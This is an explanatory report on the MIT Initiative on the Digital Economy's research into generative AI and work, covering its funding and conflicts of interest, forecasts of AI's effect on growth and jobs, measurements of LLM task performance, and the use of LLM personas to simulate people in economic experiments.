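# MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy: research on generative AI and work since 2022

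## The initiative and how it studies AI

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (IDE) is a research centre at MIT's business school, the Sloan School of Management. Its researchers study how digital technology changes firms, markets and work. The school's Center for Digital Business launched the IDE in early 2013 under Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who both worked at the center, according to ETCentric's *MIT Initiative Explores Impact of Emerging Digital Economy* (2013). The IDE's launch notice, *New MIT Sloan Initiative Targets the Digital Economy* (2013), listed four initial subjects: the future of work, big data, changing business models, and networks. Sinan Aral, a professor at MIT Sloan, now directs the IDE, with McAfee as co-director. Before 2022 its researchers studied a wide range of subjects. Its 2018 annual report (2019) featured Aral's research on the spread of false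 news and a conference on the future of work. During the pandemic, they analysed data from Facebook, SafeGraph and other companies to advise on slowing infections and reopening the economy, according to the IDE's 2025 brochure.

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, much of the IDE's research has been about generative AI, which produces new text, images, code or sound on request. Most of the systems in these studies are large language models (LLMs), which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions.

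### The research groups

The IDE lists eight research groups on its page *About Our Corporate Partnerships*. Five of them matter most for AI and jobs.

Aral leads the Applied AI group, which used to concentrate on Web3, a family of proposals for rebuilding online services on blockchains. The group now has a broader focus, according to the IDE's *Applied AI* page. Its researchers run experiments in which people work with AI teammates, which are LLMs that share a task with a person and can act on the work directly. They also study how AI agents negotiate with one another and how AI answers change web search.

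John Horton, a labour economist and former chief economist of the online labour market oDesk, leads the AI, Marketplaces and Labor Markets group. Horton and the doctoral student Benjamin Manning use LLMs as stand-ins for people in economic experiments. Another doctoral student in the group, Peyman Shahidi, works on a theory of automation in which the gain from automating one task depends on whether AI can also do the tasks next to it.

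Human-First AI, led by Renée Richardson Gosline, uses behavioural science to study how people decide whether to accept an AI's recommendations. Gosline argues for adding some deliberate friction to that decision, such as asking people to state their own reasons before they act. McAfee's group, Technology-Driven Organizations and Digital Culture, studies how firms run themselves and why some adapt faster than others.

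Neil Thompson leads AI, Quantum and Beyond and directs the FutureTech lab at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Thompson's researchers measure which work tasks LLMs can do acceptably and ask when automating those tasks is worth the cost.

Group names change often, so the same researchers can appear under different headings from one year to the next. In the 2025 brochure, Aral's group was called Generative AI and Decentralization, and McAfee's was called Accelerated Organizations.

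### What counts as IDE research

Work that carries the IDE's name has quite different origins. The connection to the IDE is clearest in two papers by Aral and Harang Ju on people who make advertisements with AI teammates. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) and *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) both acknowledge the IDE's support for the research. Ju, however, is an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University as well as a digital fellow of the IDE (LaMontagne, 2026, *AI Leaders Dive Into the Business Implications of AI at MIT*).

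In Horton's best-known paper on AI, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) propose treating an LLM as a model of human economic behaviour, which they call *Homo silicus*. For their backing, they thank another MIT centre, the Center for Collective Intelligence, along with the economist Tyler Cowen and the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. The paper is connected to the IDE through Horton, who leads one of the initiative's groups, and Manning, who presented follow-up work at its 2026 annual conference.

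McAfee's forecast of how generative AI will affect growth and jobs is further removed from the IDE. McAfee (2024) wrote *Generally Faster* as a visiting fellow at Google, which released it in April 2024. In an editor's note above McAfee's announcement, *A new report explores the economic impact of generative AI* (2024), Google described the report as McAfee's original research, done "working closely with experts across Google". Estrada (2024) presented it as a new Google report in a Fortune article, *Fears over AI killing labor demand are 'probably overblown'*. The report belongs with both the IDE's output and Google's, since McAfee wrote it and Google paid for the fellowship and published the report.

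Some of the most cited MIT research on AI and work came from outside the IDE. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, who ran a 2023 experiment on ChatGPT and professional writing, were doctoral students in MIT's Department of Economics. Their funders, as listed in the MIT News article *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, were the department, the Mercatus Center, an Emergent Ventures grant, the George and Obie Shultz Fund and a National Science Foundation fellowship, and did not include the IDE.

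### Money and interests

The IDE calls itself MIT Sloan's largest corporate-sponsored research initiative. Foundations and individual donors also contribute. Membership costs $50,000 a year, according to the IDE's *Corporate Membership* page, and its brochure lists terms of three or five years. Members see findings before the public does, and can take part in sponsored research and have teams of MIT students work on their data. A few companies are Founding Members, with a direct relationship to the lead faculty.

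The consulting company Accenture was the first of these. Accenture (2015) announced a five-year commitment that included joint research projects and a chance to contribute to the IDE's "research and technology roadmap". The IDE later wrote, on a welcome page for Accenture's staff, that it had launched two streams of research with the company and was preparing two more. Accenture was still involved in April 2026, when its executives spoke at both of the IDE's conferences that month.

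Accenture sells advice on adopting new technology, and many other members presumably want to adopt it. Their funding is more likely to influence which questions researchers take up than what answers they report. These firms have a more obvious reason to sponsor a study of how to get more out of an AI teammate than a study of how AI weakens workers' bargaining position. Open data and published analysis plans don't prevent this influence, because they apply only to studies that researchers have already decided to run.

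Member organizations also give researchers workplaces to study. Gosline's team ran field experiments with the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, a member, according to the IDE's report on the *2026 Annual Conference* (2026). Access to a working bank is valuable and hard to get otherwise, but it may give the host some influence over what the researchers can measure and publish.

Google has an interest in McAfee's report because the company sells generative AI and the report is optimistic about it. The risk of bias is greater for a forecast than for an experiment, because a forecaster has to choose which past technologies to compare with AI and assume how quickly firms will adopt it. Small differences in those choices can produce large differences in the result. No single dataset would let a sceptic settle the matter by reanalysing it, so the reader has to check the assumptions one at a time.

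Horton advises Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and discloses this in the *Homo silicus* paper. PYMNTS, in *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI's Economic Implications*, lists Horton and Cowen, one of the paper's funders, as members of a council that advises the company on AI's effects on labour markets and growth. In *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council* (Hendrick, 2025), Anton Korinek, another member, described the job as guiding research and commenting on Anthropic's own assessments of its economic impact. An adviser could come to share the company's view of those effects. But the first draft of the *Homo silicus* paper dates from 2023, about two years before the council existed, so the advisory role cannot explain the original idea.

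All three *Homo silicus* authors have a more direct interest, a financial stake in the company Expected Parrot. The paper comes with a free, open-source software package for running simulations on LLMs, and Expected Parrot's website hosts the package's documentation and the paper's worked examples. The authors therefore stand to gain if researchers and firms decide that simulated people are useful. Anyone can use their code to rerun all five of the paper's experiments on almost any LLM, which guards against one kind of error but not against selection. Horton and colleagues chose those five partly because they are simple to carry out and have clear results in humans, so rerunning them cannot show how often simulation fails on experiments without those qualities.

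Ju and Aral have the closest commercial interest. They built Pairit, the software on which people and AI teammates work together in their experiments, and cofounded Pairium to distribute it. Academic researchers get it free and others pay. Pairium also sells AI personalization, which tailors an AI to its user, and Ju and Aral argue in the personality-pairing paper that personalization is beneficial.

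Ju and Aral did a good deal in that paper to limit the damage such an interest could do. They preregistered the study by filing their plan in a public registry in advance, deposited the anonymized data, and published their analysis code. These steps matter because the design left so much room for choice. Ju and Aral measured five personality traits in each person and prompted each AI to show a high or low level of the same traits, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 pairings to test for every outcome. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about one of the 25 would look significant by luck alone (25 × 0.05 = 1.25). They applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of such false findings, and published a table showing which analyses were planned and which were exploratory.

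Registering a study does not restrict how its authors describe the results afterwards. The paper's title is about improvement, although the three largest pairing effects are all losses in advertisement quality. The title is defensible because each effect compares a high level of an AI trait with a low one, so a loss from one prompt is a gain from its opposite. Albert Scerbo, the IDE's associate director, went further in the conference report that reached its paying members, writing that personalized agents bring "outsized gains" compared with out-of-the-box LLMs. But as Ju and Aral describe the experiment, it had no ordinary, unprompted model for comparison, since every AI had a prompt that set each of the five traits high or low.

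Ju and Aral's other paper is less open. In the October 2026 version, they offer the code and data on request and do not mention Pairium in the acknowledgments. The paper's main comparison, between people who worked with a person and people who worked with an AI, has less to do with selling personalization, but it still concerns the product that Pairium distributes.

### The kinds of evidence

McAfee's forecast depends on the assumption that generative AI is a general-purpose technology, one that, like the steam engine or electricity, improves quickly, spreads to most industries and prompts further inventions. Thompson's group measures what LLMs can do now on tasks from real occupations, which provides firmer but narrower evidence. At the 2026 conference, Thompson warned against equating the replacement of tasks with the loss of jobs, partly because fitting AI into a particular workplace is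 expensive.

In a simulation, researchers ask an LLM to answer as a person would in an experiment or survey. The result shows how that model responds to that prompt and can suggest what people might do, but it can't show what they actually do. Horton and colleagues accept that findings from simulated subjects still need to be confirmed with real ones. Their simulated experiments took minutes and cost almost nothing, so a researcher can try many versions of a question before paying human participants to answer one.

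A randomized experiment assigns people to conditions by chance, so it can establish that a tool caused a change in outcomes for those people on that task. In a simple example, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals two writing tasks from their own occupations and let half of them use ChatGPT for the second. That half finished 11 minutes sooner, taking 40 per cent less time, and evaluators who did not know who had used ChatGPT rated their work 18 per cent higher. The study was limited to tasks that took 20 to 30 minutes and required no knowledge of a particular company or customer, and nobody checked the facts in the answers.

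An experiment can show cause and effect only for what it assigns at random. The personality experiment randomly assigned how each AI behaved, so the effects of the AI's traits are causal. Participants' own personalities were not assigned, so if agreeable people report better teamwork, that is a correlation, and something else about them could explain it.

A natural experiment uses a real event in place of random assignment by the researcher. Frank Nagle, a research scientist at the IDE, treated the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, as a natural experiment, using records on more than 187,000 open-source software developers from 2022 to 2024. A laboratory study could not easily match that scale or follow people through two years of ordinary work. A natural experiment can establish cause only if the people who got the tool would otherwise have changed in the same way as those who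 did not. Researchers can test whether that is plausible but cannot prove it, because nobody can observe how the same developers would have worked without Copilot.

Experiments with people are harder to repeat on newer AI models than simulations are. Noy and Zhang's participants used ChatGPT-3.5, and Ju and Aral's AI teammates ran on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Testing whether the results hold for the models of late 2026 would require recruiting hundreds of people again. Horton and colleagues ran the simulations for their first draft on versions of GPT-3 that are now obsolete, and reran them on newer models for later drafts.

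## Forecasts and measures of AI's effect on growth and jobs

### McAfee's forecast

In *Generally Faster*, McAfee predicts that generative AI will speed up economic growth sooner than the steam engine or electricity did. He starts from three features of a general-purpose technology: rapid improvement, widespread use and complementary innovations, which include new ways of working as well as inventions. James Watt's steam engine, for example, first pumped water out of coal mines. Better versions then powered factories and ships, and engineers used the engine to build the locomotive.

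McAfee finds that generative AI has all three marks. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 outscored about 10 per cent of human candidates on a version of the US bar exam in late 2022, and GPT-4 outscored 90 per cent a few months later. As evidence that the technology will spread, he cites a 2023 estimate that 80 per cent of US workers could do at least 10 per cent of their tasks twice as fast with no loss of quality. The evidence on complementary innovation was mostly anecdotal at that point. In one example, a team of business school professors used AI to test and redesign a web-based game, cutting the work from one to two weeks to a day.

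Electricity took much longer to pay off. Edison's first power station began operating in 1881, by McAfee's account, but electricity did little for the productivity of American factories until the 1920s. Power companies had to build networks, and manufacturers took years to realise that electric motors made conveyor belts, overhead cranes and assembly lines possible. AI should spread faster partly because much of its infrastructure already exists, so anyone with an internet connection can use it. Modern software is also modular, so firms can connect AI to their existing systems without long integration projects. People can also give it instructions in plain language, without learning a new interface.

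McAfee also argues that the gains have already begun. His draft for Davos in January 2024 cites studies in which call-centre workers with an AI assistant resolved 14 per cent more issues per hour, coders finished 56 per cent faster and professional writers finished 37 per cent faster. The last figure comes from Noy and Zhang's experiment, though MIT News later gave it as 40 per cent. For the effect on the whole economy, McAfee cites Goldman Sachs, which expected AI to add 0.4 percentage points to US growth over the next decade. *The impact of generative AI as a general-purpose technology*, Stackpole's account of the released report, repeats that figure. If it applies to each year's growth, the economy would be about 4 per cent larger after ten years than it would be otherwise.

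McAfee thinks fears of mass unemployment are "probably overblown". More than 85 per cent of US employment growth since 1940 came in new occupations, and an AI that takes over a quarter of a job's tasks does not remove a quarter of the jobs. He gives the example of radiology, where US employment grew by 3 per cent between 2016 and 2021, although a prominent AI researcher had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. By 2022 more than 200 AI imaging products had approval for commercial use in the US, but in most cases the software helped to read scans without taking over the whole task, and it did not help with radiologists' conversations with patients and colleagues.

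This reassurance is hard to reconcile with the rest of the forecast. Agriculture's share of the US workforce halved between 1900 and 1940, and McAfee accepts that the same change in five years would have been more painful. If AI spreads much faster than electricity did, slow transitions in the past are weaker evidence of what will happen this time. He also relied on AI being unable to do multi-step work reliably, citing a 2023 test on which people averaged 92 per cent and a leading AI system 15 per cent, but models have since become far better at long tasks.

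### From faster tasks to faster growth

The argument is weakest where it moves from faster tasks to faster growth. A worker who does 10 per cent of the job in half the usual time saves 5 per cent of the working day, and the employer gains only if the worker spends that time on something useful. Even a real saving may raise output once without raising growth for long. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast the light bulb with the electric dynamo. The light bulb raised productivity until every workplace had it, and then growth returned to its old rate. The dynamo kept leading to new products and factory designs, so its effect on growth lasted longer.

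Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, calculated what the task studies would mean for the whole economy. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, reasons that if AI's benefits come from making tasks cheaper, then:

gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 working paper, estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by 0.66 per cent over ten years. It estimates that about 20 per cent of work by value is exposed to AI and that firms can profitably automate 23 per cent of that within the decade, so about 4.6 per cent of tasks are affected. AI cuts labour costs on those tasks by 27 per cent, which lowers their total costs by 14.4 per cent because labour is only a little over half of all costs. Multiplying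 the share of tasks by the cost saving gives the productivity gain (0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066). This is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, about a sixth of the Goldman Sachs figure, although Goldman's is for GDP, which also rises when firms invest more.

The two forecasts are based partly on the same experiments. Acemoglu's 27 per cent is the average of the results for call-centre workers and professional writers, and McAfee lists both. The disagreement is mainly about how much of the economy will see those savings. Acemoglu's 23 per cent comes from an earlier study of computer vision (software that interprets images) by Thompson's group. That figure is an unreliable guide to LLMs, because a firm can often put an LLM to a new use just by writing a different prompt. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies the same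 formula to a wider range of occupations and estimates a gain of 1.5 per cent by 2035.

Before Acemoglu published his calculation, McAfee had argued that the largest gains would come when people redesigned whole processes and organizations around AI, as manufacturers eventually redesigned their factories around electricity. A formula that counts savings on existing tasks leaves those gains out.

Redesigning the factory was the slow part of electrification. A firm with an internet connection can start using AI through a chat window in an afternoon, but it still has to work out who should do what afterwards. McAfee's reasons for expecting speed are good reasons to expect fast adoption, but much weaker reasons to expect fast reorganization, which he expects to produce most of the growth.

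### Productivity and jobs in 2026

AI adoption has been quick but often superficial. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) report that half of US workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 per cent used it daily. Estimates for firms vary widely. In a representative Census Bureau survey, about 17 per cent of US firms used AI in March 2026, while McKinsey reported 88 per cent from a sample with many large corporations.

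Baily and colleagues assessed generative AI using McAfee's three criteria. They found "suggestive evidence" that it is a general-purpose technology, which is more cautious than the "substantial evidence" in their 2025 paper. They still consider its effect on labour productivity uncertain.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and found that they perceived larger productivity gains than the researchers could measure. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. This gives McAfee some support, since Acemoglu's formula is about cost savings.

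Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on economy-wide productivity has been small so far. Productivity growth has picked up, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. The economist Alex Imas disagrees in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reading a large upward revision to the official data in March 2026 as a sign of gains from AI. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis three months after that revision and still found little effect, so their reading seems safer for now.

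AI has raised GDP more clearly through the building of data centres than through the use of AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy with and without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to US GDP. The boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. McAfee's forecast covers the growth that comes from people working with AI, which Furman leaves out of the simulation. Furman calls the signs of that growth "debatable and not large".

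None of this refutes the forecast yet, because Goldman Sachs did not expect a measurable effect on US GDP until 2027, as Estrada reported when McAfee's report came out. It doesn't confirm Acemoglu's forecast either, because an extra 0.07 percentage points a year would be almost impossible to see in national statistics. The two forecasts should become easier to tell apart in the next few years, as it becomes clearer whether growth has sped up noticeably.

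The evidence on jobs is closer to what McAfee expected, except for people early in their careers. Carollo and colleagues find small and mixed effects on the labour market overall, but some effect on this group and in a few narrow occupations. McAfee had expected AI to be especially good for newcomers because, in the task studies, it improved the work of the least experienced people most. Employers can respond to that improvement by training juniors faster or by hiring fewer of them.

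### How well AI does real tasks

National statistics respond slowly to a new technology, so Thompson's group directly measured what LLMs can do. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They chose tasks on which GPT-4 estimated an LLM could save at least 10 per cent of the time, and prepared one or two concrete examples of each. Five of 41 models then answered each example in no more than 700 words.

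People with experience of the work gave more than 60,000 ratings, scoring each answer from 1 to 9 on how they thought a manager would see it. A score of 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits. The models reached that level in 60 per cent of cases, and in 27 per cent their work was better than an average worker's. The share scoring at least 7 ranged from about 50 per cent on legal tasks to 69 per cent on the written side of installation, maintenance and repair.

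The title contrasts two ways in which AI could take over work. In a crashing wave, models go in a short time from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, they improve gradually at short and long tasks alike. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide. Across all models, success fell only slowly as tasks got longer:

log-odds of a usable answer = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes a person needs)

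The models' estimated success rate is about 73 per cent for a one-minute task and roughly half for a two-week task. Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount at every task length. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continued, they would succeed on 88 to 97 per cent of attempts at most of these tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat that projection as an upper bound, since it assumes no slowdown.

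These results probably overstate how well the models would do in a workplace. Raters judged written answers that nobody had to rely on. Each prompt also contained all the information the model needed. When a task takes a person two weeks, finding the information may be most of the work, so the model may have faced a much shorter task than the rater had in mind. That would also make the models' success seem to decline less with task length than it really does. Open Philanthropy and a technology company, which the paper does not name, funded the study.

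METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

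Thompson's group found an even shorter doubling time of 2.7 months, but a doubling reflects a much smaller improvement on their tasks. When Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's original data, they found that success fell four times as steeply with task length as on the Thompson group's tasks, with a slope of 1.08 compared with 0.27. If a model succeeds 60 per cent of the time on one task, it would succeed on a task ten times as long about 53 per cent of the time by the Thompson group's slope and about 34 per cent by METR's. Because success depends less on length on the Thompson group's tasks, doubling the feasible length near the 50 per cent mark takes a gain of only about 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 on METR's. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to track the success rate itself.

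Mertens and colleagues also examined why METR's slope is steeper. Removing METR's shortest tasks barely changed it, and errors in the reported task times would have to be implausibly large to explain the gap. They think the kind of task matters more. One bug can make a program fail its test, and a longer program has more places for a bug, whereas a memo with one weak paragraph may still be usable.

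METR's newest tests suggest that progress on checkable tasks does not carry over fully to tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour time horizon in software therefore does not mean AI can do 27 hours of any office job.

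### Why it pays to automate adjacent tasks

Checking each piece of an AI's work takes up some of the time the AI saves. Demirer, Horton, his IDE colleague Shahidi and others build a theory of automation around this checking time in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026).

In their model a job is a sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or have an AI do it and check the result. The worker can also give the AI several adjacent steps as a single request, which they call a chain, and check only the final output. If the AI gets any step wrong, the worker has to try the whole chain again. The expected time is:

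time to prompt for and check the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Each q is the AI's chance of getting one step right.

Demirer and colleagues illustrate chains with a data scientist who fetches data, analyses it and drafts a report. Suppose that fetching the data takes 1 hour by hand and the other two steps take 5 hours each. Suppose also that each attempt with AI takes the worker 1 hour of prompting and checking, and that the AI gets each step right 90 per cent of the time.

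| Arrangement | Expected hours |
|---|---|
| All three steps by hand | 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 |
| Fetch by hand; AI analyses and drafts, with a check after each | 1 + 1.11 + 1.11 = 3.22 |
| Fetch by hand; AI analyses and drafts as one chain | 1 + 1.23 = 2.23 |
| AI does all three steps as one chain | 1.37 |

It can make sense to give an AI a step that a person does better. Fetching the data takes 1 hour by hand and 1.11 hours with AI, so the worker should do it by hand if that is the whole job. But if the AI is already doing the next two steps, having it fetch the data too adds only 0.14 hours. The worker would check the report anyway, so the added time comes only from a somewhat higher chance of having to start again.

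The order of the work matters because a step that AI does badly can break up a chain of steps that AI could otherwise do in one attempt. Demirer and colleagues describe a ten-step job in which AI always succeeds at half the steps and succeeds at the others only one time in ten. Each step takes 5 hours by hand, and each AI attempt takes 1 hour. The job takes 30 hours if the steps AI does well alternate with the others, but 26 if they come first, because AI can then do all five in one attempt. Counting the tasks that AI could do, as in McAfee's 80 per cent figure, doesn't account for their order.

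To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined O*NET tasks with Anthropic's data on how people use its models. The steps people gave to AI tended to be adjacent. When a similar step appeared in different occupations, people were more likely to use AI for it where they also used AI for the neighbouring steps. However, the test relies on a GPT model's ordering of the steps in each occupation rather than on observed workflows.

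The theory's most doubtful assumption is that checking a finished report takes the same effort however many steps the AI did, and that the check catches every failure. A worker reading a polished report may not notice that the AI fetched the wrong data. If the worker has to go back through the earlier steps to be sure, a chain of AI steps loses much of its advantage.

If the assumption roughly holds, the model offers one explanation of how AI could have small effects for years and large ones later. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a firm whose work has two steps: a short, highly skilled one that is hard for AI, and a long, less skilled one that is easy for it. They rate AI quality from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it never fails. As quality rises from 0.25 to 0.77, the firm uses AI only for the easy step, and its costs fall slowly from 18 to about 12.5. Above 0.77, it becomes cheaper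 to have AI do both steps in a chain, and costs fall steeply towards 2 as quality improves further. Today's weak productivity figures fit this pattern, but they would fit equally well if AI never passed the threshold in most firms.

The same example is less reassuring about jobs than McAfee's example of radiologists. Below the threshold, the firm employs a highly skilled worker and a less skilled one, but above it the firm needs only the less skilled worker, who manages the whole chain. Radiologists kept their jobs partly because AI did only one part of their work, and workers have less of that protection in occupations where AI can do several consecutive tasks.

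## Language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments

Horton's simulations use LLMs to generate hypotheses about people. One of the experiments is about how employers respond to a minimum wage when hiring, but none of the work measures how AI affects jobs.

### Homo silicus

Economists often start from *Homo economicus*, an idealized person who always makes the choice that best serves their goals. They give this person money, preferences and information, then work out mathematically what the person would do. In 2023 Horton proposed using an LLM similarly. The researcher describes the preferences, information and situation in a prompt, then observes the LLM's answer instead of deducing it.

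The main advantage of LLMs is flexibility. An equation for how one person shares money with another doesn't cover three people until an economist extends it, but a researcher can add a third person to a prompt in one sentence. The drawback is that nobody can check an LLM's answer line by line, as they could a derivation.

Horton and colleagues give two reasons to expect LLMs' answers to resemble people's. The models are trained on published social science and on ordinary writing in which people bargain, shop and complain about prices. They are also further trained to follow instructions, so they usually act on their persona, the part of the prompt that sets out who they are or what they care about. Economists tend to trust what people do more than what they say, which looks like a serious problem for a model trained on text. Horton and colleagues reply that the text also records purchases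 and ratings, and includes people candidly explaining how they make decisions.

Horton wrote the first draft alone. For the February 2026 revision, he worked with Manning and Apostolos Filippas of Fordham University. They replaced GPT-3 with dozens of newer models, tested whether results hold when the wording changes, and showed how to calibrate personas against human data.

### Price rises and minimum wages

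In a 1986 study, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked Canadians about a hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82 per cent called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same question, giving it six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and setting the raised price at $16, $20, $40 or $100. They collected 100 answers for each combination of persona and price, or 2,400 in all.

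The left-leaning personas always judged the rise to $20 unfair or very unfair, while the conservative and libertarian ones were more tolerant. The personas generally judged larger rises less fair. The ordering by politics largely held when the researchers translated the question into ten languages, although the "liberal" persona's answers were then slightly to the right of the "moderate" one's. It also held when they had GPT-4 invent other goods and sellers, including ten versions designed to break the pattern.

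The answers were too uniform to represent a population. In about half of the 24 combinations, all 100 answers were identical, whereas real socialists would presumably disagree among themselves about a $1 rise. A simulation like this may be right about the direction of a difference but far off on its size.

The hiring simulation follows a field experiment in which Horton randomly assigned minimum wages to employers in an online labour market. Those employers hired almost as many people as before but shifted towards more productive workers. In the simulation, an employer chooses between two applicants for a dishwashing job. One has a year's experience and asks for $12 to $17 an hour, and the other has none and asks for $13. A minimum wage of $15 raises any lower request to $15. Across 43 models, the minimum wage raised the hired worker's pay by $1.31 an hour, or by $1.98 when the prompt gave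 $12 as the typical wage.

Much of that increase would occur even if hiring choices stayed the same. An employer who always hired the experienced applicant would pay $1 more on average under the minimum wage, and one who always hired the novice would pay $2 more. The change in who was hired is more informative. The minimum wage raised the experienced applicant's chance of being hired by 8 percentage points, or by 26.5 points when the prompt stated the typical wage. An experienced applicant who asked for $15 now costs the same as a novice who asked for $13, so the employer can get the experience at no extra cost. The shift toward experienced applicants matches the direction of Horton's field result. The simulation could not test whether total hiring would fall, because the prompt required the employer to hire someone.

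### Calibrating simulated subjects

Language models without personas can be poor substitutes for people. Horton and colleagues showed this with dictator games from a 2002 study by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which one player chooses between two ways of paying both players. Without personas, Llama 3 tended to choose selfishly, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to maximize the total payout, and neither pattern was close to what people did.

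The models followed personas almost perfectly, so the researchers wrote three: an efficient one that cares only about the players' total payoff, an inequity-averse one that cares only about fairness between the players, and a self-interested one. They searched for the mix whose combined choices came closest to people's across six games. For GPT-4o, the best mix was 37 per cent efficient, 10 per cent inequity-averse and 53 per cent self-interested.

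The table shows what this mix predicts in four of the games if each persona follows its instruction exactly. Each pair gives the other player's payment first and the dictator's second.

| Left or Right | Efficient | Inequity-averse | Self-interested | Predicted to choose Left | People who chose Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) or (750, 375) | Right | Left | Left | 10 + 53 = 63% | 52% |
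| (300, 600) or (700, 500) | Right | Right | Left | 53% | 67% |
| (200, 700) or (600, 600) | Right | Right | Left | 53% | 27% |
| (800, 200) or (0, 0) | Left | Right | Left | 37 + 53 = 90% | 100% |

The two middle games show the limits of the method. In both, the dictator can give up 100 so that the other player gains 400. Each of the three personas makes the same choice in both games, so any mix of them predicts that the same share of people will keep the money in each. But two-thirds of people kept it when giving it up would have left them with less than the other player, and only about a quarter did when it would have made the two equal. Personas that each care about a single thing cannot capture someone who is generous up to the point of equality.

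The calculation of the weights may also contain an error. For a game not in the table, a choice between (400, 400) and (750, 400), the paper's chart shows 31 per cent of people choosing Left, but the calculation uses 68 per cent. If 68 per cent is wrong, the weights are somewhat inaccurate.

As a harder test, the researchers applied the mix to two-stage games that had played no part in choosing it. In these games, the first player either accepts a fixed split or lets the second player choose between two others. Calibration cut the mean squared error across models from 0.182 to 0.094. The square root of this error, a measure of the typical miss, fell from about 43 percentage points to about 31, which is still large. In a few cases calibration made the match worse, by as much as 42 points.

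### Predicting games nobody had played

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, tried calibration on a much larger scale. They started from a game by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Both get what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Someone who doesn't think ahead asks for 20, the largest guaranteed amount. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on.

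In the original study, 62 per cent of students asked for 17 or 18, and only 12 per cent asked for 19. GPT-4o without a persona asked for 19 in 87 per cent of 1,000 runs. Manning and Horton cite a 2024 study by Gao and colleagues in which models given demographic personas still mostly asked for 19.

They instead wrote ten personas, most of them defined by how many steps ahead the player thinks, and weighted them to fit the students' choices. A persona that varies between one and three steps received nearly half the weight. The weighted mix also beat plain GPT-4o on two variants of the game, run by Arad and Rubinstein, that had not been used in the fitting.

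For comparison, Manning and Horton calibrated personas that had nothing to do with strategy. Given 20 historical figures, the fitting procedure put 89 per cent of the weight on Julius Caesar, and the result was still far from the students' choices. Changing the weights could not help much, because being Caesar has no bearing on how many shekels to ask for. Another set consisted of instructions such as "You always pick 17". These reproduced the students' choices perfectly, since any distribution of choices can be made by mixing single numbers, but they failed once the payoffs changed and made no sense in a new version with numbers from 1 to 10. An LLM told to think two steps ahead can work out what that means under new rules, because the instruction describes a way of choosing rather than a particular choice.

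The method therefore has two parts. Researchers use theory to develop personas relevant to the decision, then test them on a different game to identify those that only fit the first.

For the main test, the researchers varied six features of the game, including the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it, which produced 883,320 distinct games. They drew 1,500 at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each. After exclusions, 4,249 people remained. The personas and weights still came from the original shekel game. On average, the calibrated mix gave people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that uncalibrated GPT-4o gave them, and 1.38 times the probability given by the Nash equilibrium, a standard game-theory prediction. Because the games were a random sample, the result should hold on average across all 883,320, but it provides little evidence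 about behaviour in other games.

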